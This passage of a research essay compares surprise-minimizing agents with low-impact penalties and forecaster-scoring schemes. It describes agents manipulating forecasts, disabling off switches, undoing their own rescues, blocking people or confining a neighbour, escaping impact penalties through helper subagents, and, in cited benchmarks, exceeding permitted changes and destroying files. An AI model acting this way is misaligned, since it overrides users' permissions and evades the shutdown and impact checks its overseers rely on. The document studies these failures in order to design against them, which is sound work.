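A short push can have lasting effects when an algorithm learns from how users respond. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from users' behavior during the campaign and changed what it showed them, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. However, the experiment measured engagement and doesn't show whether users became easier to predict.

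Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, directly tested how predictions affect people. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI had supposedly predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Since the contents were already fixed, taking both always paid a dollar more. In one study, 15.3% of participants took only the second box when a random process filled it, compared with 42% to 45% when they believed an AI had predicted their choice.

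This effect on behaviour was strong, but it made people harder to predict as a group. Someone who guessed "both boxes" for everybody would have been right about 85% of the time with the random process, but only 55% to 58% of the time with the AI.

In another study, 201 people played five rounds. The AI always predicted that some of them would take one box and that the rest would take both. The overall accuracy of these predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% as participants adapted, but it rose only in the group predicted to take both boxes. For that group the second box was always empty, so anyone who defied the prediction got nothing that round and had a good reason to stop. Naito and Shirado call the rise in accuracy consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, but these payoffs offer a simpler explanation.

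### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's remedy for steered decisions is to ask two or more forecasters and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards add up to zero. The decision-maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gives for it, and takes the action that looks best.

In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose two forecasters both claim that the first action has only a 20% chance of success. The decision-maker takes the second action, and both forecasters receive zero. If one of them instead tells the truth, the decision-maker takes the first action. Before the forecasters' scores are subtracted from each other, the honest forecaster's expected score is −0.693 and the liar's is −0.916, so the honest one gains 0.223 at the liar's expense. Steering the decision-maker to the more predictable action raises both scores equally,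 so the subtraction cancels that gain.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report), the decision-maker takes the best action and all forecasters are honest about it. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum payments can achieve this among rules that don't favor particular actions, outcomes or forecasters, so incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

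For the experiments, Hudson built a toy world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the context. The training procedure deliberately created an incentive to manipulate by taking into account how each forecast would change the decision. Models trained without zero-sum scores became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving when the fall began. With zero-sum scores, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster when the two competing forecasts differed slightly. The experiments support the remedy where the incentive exists, but they don't measure how often ordinary training would create it.

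The theorem assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. If one of them understood the second action better than its rivals, it would expect to outscore them on that action, so its expected score would again depend on the decision. The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about several restaurants without specifying what to order, so a forecaster could still influence the choice of dish. Longer lists are manageable because the decision-maker can compare one half of the list with the other and repeat with the chosen half, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand actions.

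A system that favors predictable worlds could exploit a choice among self-fulfilling forecasts. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, removes that choice by requiring the system to report a range set by a fixed rule. If a bank run had a 50% chance without any forecast, the reported range under Heitzig's assumptions would be 10% to 50%. Readers learn less from such a range than from a single probability.

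### From forecasting to acting

An agent that acts directly has no need to lie. In Othman and Sandholm's example, it would take the second action itself, for the same gain of 0.131. The dispute about training also matters less for such an agent, because SMiRL's training scores the results of the agent's actions, and this is the case in which Finnveden expected a system to exploit its influence. A surprise minimizer is therefore more likely than a forecaster to have the incentive that the general argument for suppression describes.

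Forecasters are more limited than surprise minimizers in two other ways. A forecaster scored separately on each question has no reason to accept a struggle now in exchange for quiet later, whereas a surprise minimizer tries to minimize its total surprise over time. A forecaster also depends on people to believe its forecasts and act on them. Hudson, citing Hubinger and colleagues, mentions the extreme case that a dead human is much more predictable than a live one. A forecaster could cause deaths only through people's responses to its forecasts, while a strong surprise minimizer could have more direct means.

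Hudson's remedy would also change such an agent's goal. Suppose two agents each receive their own score minus the other's. Locking up the neighbour reduces the surprise of both equally, so neither gains. But the agents are now competing to understand the neighbour instead of minimizing surprise. If only one of them knows the neighbour's book of sixteen songs, each song carries 4 bits of surprise for that agent and 200 for its rival. The agent with the book then has a reason to keep the neighbour singing and to hide the book from its rival.

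## How keeping the world still differs from changing it little

Designers who fear that a capable agent will disrupt its surroundings can reward it for changing little. This differs from rewarding it for keeping things predictable, because a surprise minimizer may have a reason to rebuild a noisy world that a low-impact agent could leave as it is.

### How a low-impact objective works

A low-impact objective combines a task reward with a penalty for changing the world relative to a baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

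reward = r − β · d(s; s′).

Here r is the task reward, s is the state after the agent's action, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β scales the penalty for deviation. An agent taking the shortest path across a room might break a vase, and one making an omelette has to break eggs. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the small gain from the shortcut but not the large reward for the omelette.

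The simplest choice for d is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. But this treats a hundred broken vases like one, because either way there is no going back. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose relative reachability, which averages the loss of access over all possible states x:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

|S| is the number of states, and R(s; x) is a number between 0 and 1 for how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the undiscounted version, R is the probability of getting there at all if the agent tries its best. In the discounted version, each step on the way also reduces R slightly, for example by 1%.

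Suppose the only things that can change are three vases, each whole or broken, which makes eight states. The agent can reach all eight while the vases are whole, four after it breaks one vase, two after it breaks two, and only one after it breaks all three. The deviation is 1/2 for one broken vase, 3/4 for two and 7/8 for three. So the deviation increases with the damage, although the first vase accounts for more than half of the total.

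Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with a set of auxiliary goals and measure how an action affects the agent's ability to pursue each one. Their attainable utility penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect from goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, and ∅ means doing nothing. The method divides the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue the goals after doing nothing, then subtracts a multiple of the result from the task reward. The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people want. Randomly generated goals worked in small grid worlds, and as few as five were enough.

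This penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being switched off gains ability compared with one that does nothing. In experiments by Turner and colleagues, an agent penalized only for losses disabled its off switch, while an agent penalized for both did not.

### The goat, the fence and the house

In the goat example from Rhinehart and colleagues, the agent also chops down a tree before it builds the fence and the house. Its reward doesn't compare the landscape with how it looked before. A change lowers the reward only if it makes things less predictable or takes the agent through unfamiliar states, and those states become familiar over time.

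The visit-counting model, used again here with the states "fenced" and "unfenced", shows how fast surprise fades. After 100 steps without a fence, the first step with one carries 6.7 bits of surprise, the hundredth about 1 bit, and the thousandth about 0.14. An impact penalty measured from the starting state doesn't fade like this. If nobody can put the tree back, the penalty for cutting it down is as large at the thousandth step as at the first.

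Rhinehart and colleagues were partly inspired by Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that controls a door between two compartments of gas. In their version, the demon opens and closes the door until all the particles are on one side. The gas then has fewer possible arrangements, but the demon has had to move a great many particles. A low-impact agent with no task involving the gas would leave the particles spread across both compartments.

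The two objectives also penalize different kinds of events. The random neighbour causes 2 bits of surprise per step, but none of the neighbour's four activities rules out the others, so undiscounted relative reachability gives a deviation of zero. A neighbour who eats a sandwich at noon every day makes an irreversible change but hardly surprises an agent that uses the time of day to make its forecasts.

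If the agent can take the fence down again, that change is reversible too, and undiscounted relative reachability penalizes felling the tree but not building the fence. A low-impact agent whose task doesn't involve the goat has no motive to build the fence, but the penalty wouldn't deter an agent that had a motive.

### Measuring change from the starting state

The contrast is weakest when the baseline is the starting state, because the penalty then includes changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt.

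Performance was scaled so that 1 is the best possible and 0 means that the agent interfered. An agent without any penalty scored 0.8, so it usually left the dish alone. When the agent had a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty measured from the starting state, the score fell to 0. The agent prevented the meal because, once the person has eaten, it can no longer reach any state that contains the dish. The researchers tried eight values of the penalty weight β for each penalty and kept the best, so a badly chosen weight doesn't explain the result. Turner and colleagues found the same problem in a test where a pallet moves towards a person. The agent with a starting-state baseline went out of its way to block the pallet.

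A starting-state agent can suppress what other people do, much like a surprise minimizer that must keep the world still. But the starting-state agent preserves the original arrangement, while a surprise minimizer can accept any arrangement that stays the same.

### Measuring change from inaction

An inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the meal no longer counts as a deviation. With this baseline, the agent performed near-optimally in the restaurant under every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tested.

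It causes trouble when the agent's task is to prevent something. In another of their worlds, a vase travels along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Had the agent done nothing, the vase would have broken, so a whole vase is a deviation for the rest of the episode. Agents with several versions of the penalty took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back on the belt to break. This is called offsetting. An agent without a penalty scored 0.98 here, so the safety measure caused the damage. (Relative reachability avoided the problem when it was undiscounted and counted only losses, since rescuing the vase then carried no penalty.)

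The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The rescue counts as a change once, when the agent earns the reward for it, and after that the intact vase is part of the baseline. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tested with this baseline did well on both the sushi and vase tasks. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the same baseline, partly to avoid penalizing one action several times.

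A stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase breaks a few steps later, and by then the baseline includes the breakage. Simulating both branches into the future, with the agent doing nothing in each, fixes this. Turner and colleagues show how much this can matter with an auxiliary goal that gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. If the agent disables its off switch shortly before a shutdown, the penalty without look-ahead is 1. If the comparison were with actually being shut down, the penalty would be 250 at the discount factor they used.

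With look-ahead, the full method was the only one to avoid all five problems tested: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the off switch, offsetting and interference. The agents that looked ahead had perfect models of very small worlds, so the result shows which incentives each design creates but doesn't show that the method would work at scale.

Doing nothing isn't always a sensible baseline either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then carries no penalty, because the coffee would have spilled anyway. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, these baselines are meant to measure impact, not how well an agent performs.

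### One room, four objectives

We can compare the objectives using a room with a door and a vase. At every step, a person is equally likely to be inside or outside. The vase is whole or broken and the door is locked or unlocked, so there are eight states. The agent can lock or unlock the door and move or break the vase.

The surprise minimizer works like SMiRL and is scored on the state of the whole room. The other three agents use undiscounted relative reachability, counting gains in reachability as well as losses. Breaking the vase makes four of the eight states unreachable, which changes d by 1/2.

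| Objective | The person comes and goes | The person wants to break the vase for a mosaic | The agent has earned a reward for catching a falling vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise minimization | Locks the door to save 1 bit per step | Locks the door, or breaks the vase early | Puts the vase where it can't fall |
| Penalty from the starting state | Leaves the door alone | Locks the door to avoid β/2 per step | Keeps the vase whole |
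| Penalty from inaction | Leaves the door alone | Lets the person break it | Breaks the vase to avoid β/2 per step |
| Penalty from stepwise inaction | Leaves the door alone | Lets the person break it | Keeps the vase whole |

The surprise minimizer might break the vase if the door had no lock. The agent starts with an empty record, so a vase that is broken from the first step soon becomes normal, and it can't surprise the agent by breaking later. A low-impact agent with a starting-state baseline would protect the vase instead.

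The three low-impact agents leave the door alone in the first column because they have no reason to lock it. Locking it wouldn't reduce their reward, though, since they could unlock it again.

### Reactions and helpers

Researchers call an agent "clingy" if it avoids having effects itself and also stops people from having them. The agent that took away the sushi was clingy. The stepwise baseline removes much of the incentive to be clingy, because once the agent has acted, people's reactions are part of the baseline and the agent gains nothing by stopping them.

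The agent could still have a reason to constrain people before it acts. Suppose its task is to deliver a tin of paint, which the neighbour will then use to repaint the house. If the agent simulates the future before delivering the tin, the new paintwork counts as an effect of the delivery. The agent could reduce the penalty by locking the neighbour in first, and the lock itself adds no penalty under undiscounted relative reachability.

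Designers could exclude people's reactions from the penalty, but then the agent could get people to do whatever it would be penalized for doing itself. For example, it could persuade or threaten someone into breaking a vase. This is hard to distinguish from someone deciding on their own to break a vase after seeing what the agent did, at least without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

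The agent could also use a machine instead of a person. Stuart Armstrong describes this loophole in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. The attainable utility penalty depends on how well the agent itself could pursue the auxiliary goals, so the agent can escape it by building a helper, or subagent:

1. The agent programs the helper to watch what it does.
2. If the agent ever starts pursuing an auxiliary goal, the helper assists or hinders it just enough to keep its prospects unchanged.
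3. Otherwise, the helper does whatever the agent wanted done.
4. The agent activates the helper and does nothing from then on.

The penalty compares only what would happen if the agent pursued the auxiliary goals, so building the helper incurs no penalty. From then on the agent does nothing, which is never penalized under the stepwise baseline, while the helper can change the world by any amount.

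Simulating the future with the agent doing nothing limits the helper, because the helper can't tell the agent's simulated inactivity from real inactivity. But this in effect creates an inaction baseline that starts when the helper is built, and Armstrong shows that a weaker form of the loophole survives under that baseline. For example, the agent might face a penalty for going near a button because it could then press it. A helper that walks past the button without pressing it adds nothing to the penalty, as long as the agent can't order it to press the button.

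Armstrong thinks this undermines attainable utility much more than relative reachability. Attainable utility is meant to limit an agent's power, and an independent helper gets around that limit. Relative reachability is meant to keep states within reach, and a helper that doesn't obey the agent can't restore access that the agent has lost. The agent may not need a helper, since it could instead restrict its own future actions, for example by making itself unable to turn towards the button.

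### Adding an impact penalty to a surprise minimizer

Designers could subtract an impact penalty from a surprise minimizer's reward. How well this works depends on whether suppression is reversible and how often the penalty applies.

In the earlier numbers, the wall adds 10 bits and then 0.2 per step, while removing the neighbour adds 60 bits. If removal is certain to work, it becomes the better option after 250 steps. Now suppose that removal makes 80% of all states unreachable and that β is 1,000 bits. A stepwise penalty adds 800 bits once, so removal becomes the better option only after 4,250 steps. The penalty therefore protects the neighbour from an agent that looks a thousand steps ahead, but not from one that looks ten thousand ahead.

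An inaction baseline applies the penalty at every step. Any β above 0.25 then makes removal worse than the wall over any horizon, because the penalty alone exceeds the 0.2 bits per step that the wall lets through. But this baseline also brings back offsetting, in which the agent undoes the effects of its own actions. If the agent had pulled the neighbour out of a fire, a penalty that counts gains would treat the neighbour's survival as a deviation, and undoing the rescue would reduce that penalty. The surprise term would also favour undoing the rescue, since a living neighbour is harder to predict.

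Penalising changes relative to a starting-state baseline would give the agent a second reason to interfere with its neighbour. It would already stop the neighbour from doing unpredictable things because they cause surprise, and the penalty would lead it to stop irreversible things too.

None of the baselines does much to prevent confinement. If the agent locks the neighbour up but could open the door later, undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of zero. With discounting, suppose the locked door counts as a deviation of 0.01 because it takes one more step to reach the states in which the neighbour is free. Locking the neighbour up saves close to 2,000 bits over a thousand steps. A one-time penalty would need a β of almost 200,000 to outweigh that saving, and at that weight, the first broken vase in the earlier example would count for nearly 100,000 bits. With an ordinary weight,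 the agent would probably imprison the neighbour instead of killing them.

Attainable utility has a similar weakness. Locking the door now may hardly change what the agent can achieve, because an agent that leaves it open could still lock it at the next step. Both measures track the agent's options, so they can miss the options that confinement takes away from the neighbour.

A penalty could be based directly on the number of options people have. Each halving of the random neighbour's options saves the agent 1 bit per step, so if each halving also added a penalty of more than 1 bit per step, confining the neighbour would never benefit the agent, whatever the horizon. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) goes further and bases the agent's objective on measures of human power. The paper describes expected side effects, including a redistribution of power between people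 and possibly a wider gap in power between individuals and AI systems.

Another option is to rank the objectives instead of trading them off. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks deference to people first, followed by access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and finally the task. The weights are so far apart that success at the task can't make up for violating a higher-ranked objective. If minimizing surprise were the task, the gains from a longer horizon could no longer outweigh the penalty.

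But the proof requires the task's value to stay within a known limit. Surprise doesn't always do so, and total surprise also grows with the number of steps. The low-impact term compares the agent's beliefs after acting with a reference in which the world stays as it is. This suits the one-round game in which Nayebi defines the term, but in a world that changes by itself, it could penalize the agent for changes its neighbours make, as a starting-state baseline does.

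### Permission instead of a baseline

Recent work on language model agents, which use software tools to carry out people's requests, often checks what the user allowed instead of comparing against a baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of permitted changes, and any other change counted as a violation, even if it could be undone. By this standard, locking the neighbour's door would be a violation. Violations occurred in 15.2% of runs, and in 38.8% of runs where the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked first. The test doesn't measure how much harm resulted.

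*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that resembles suppression. A user asks an agent to append one file to another with a script that can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. The agent empties the source file. The result stays the same however often the script runs, but only because the agent has destroyed the source of further changes. Nobody had rewarded this agent for low surprise. The user had asked for stability and had not told it to preserve the file.

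Leading agents completed 95% of the tasks in this benchmark, but only 37% without causing the harm being tested for. These figures don't show how often such harm occurs in ordinary use, since Chen and colleagues built the benchmark from tasks on which weaker agents had already caused it. Reports from real use can't provide a rate either, but they show how far the damage can spread. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 207 incidents and exploits involving agents' access to files, and 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on.

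Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, connect these problems to older research on side effects. They label each tool by whether it only computes, reads, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible, and the agent has to ask before using an irreversible tool. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipient may already have read it. Small models learned to ask before using familiar tools, but often didn't ask before using new ones.

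This approach would stop a surprise minimizer from removing its neighbour without permission if the labels covered every way to do it, but a strong agent could probably find ways that nobody had labelled. If a lock counts as a correctable change, the agent could also lock the neighbour's door without asking, unless the designers had listed whose doors it may lock.
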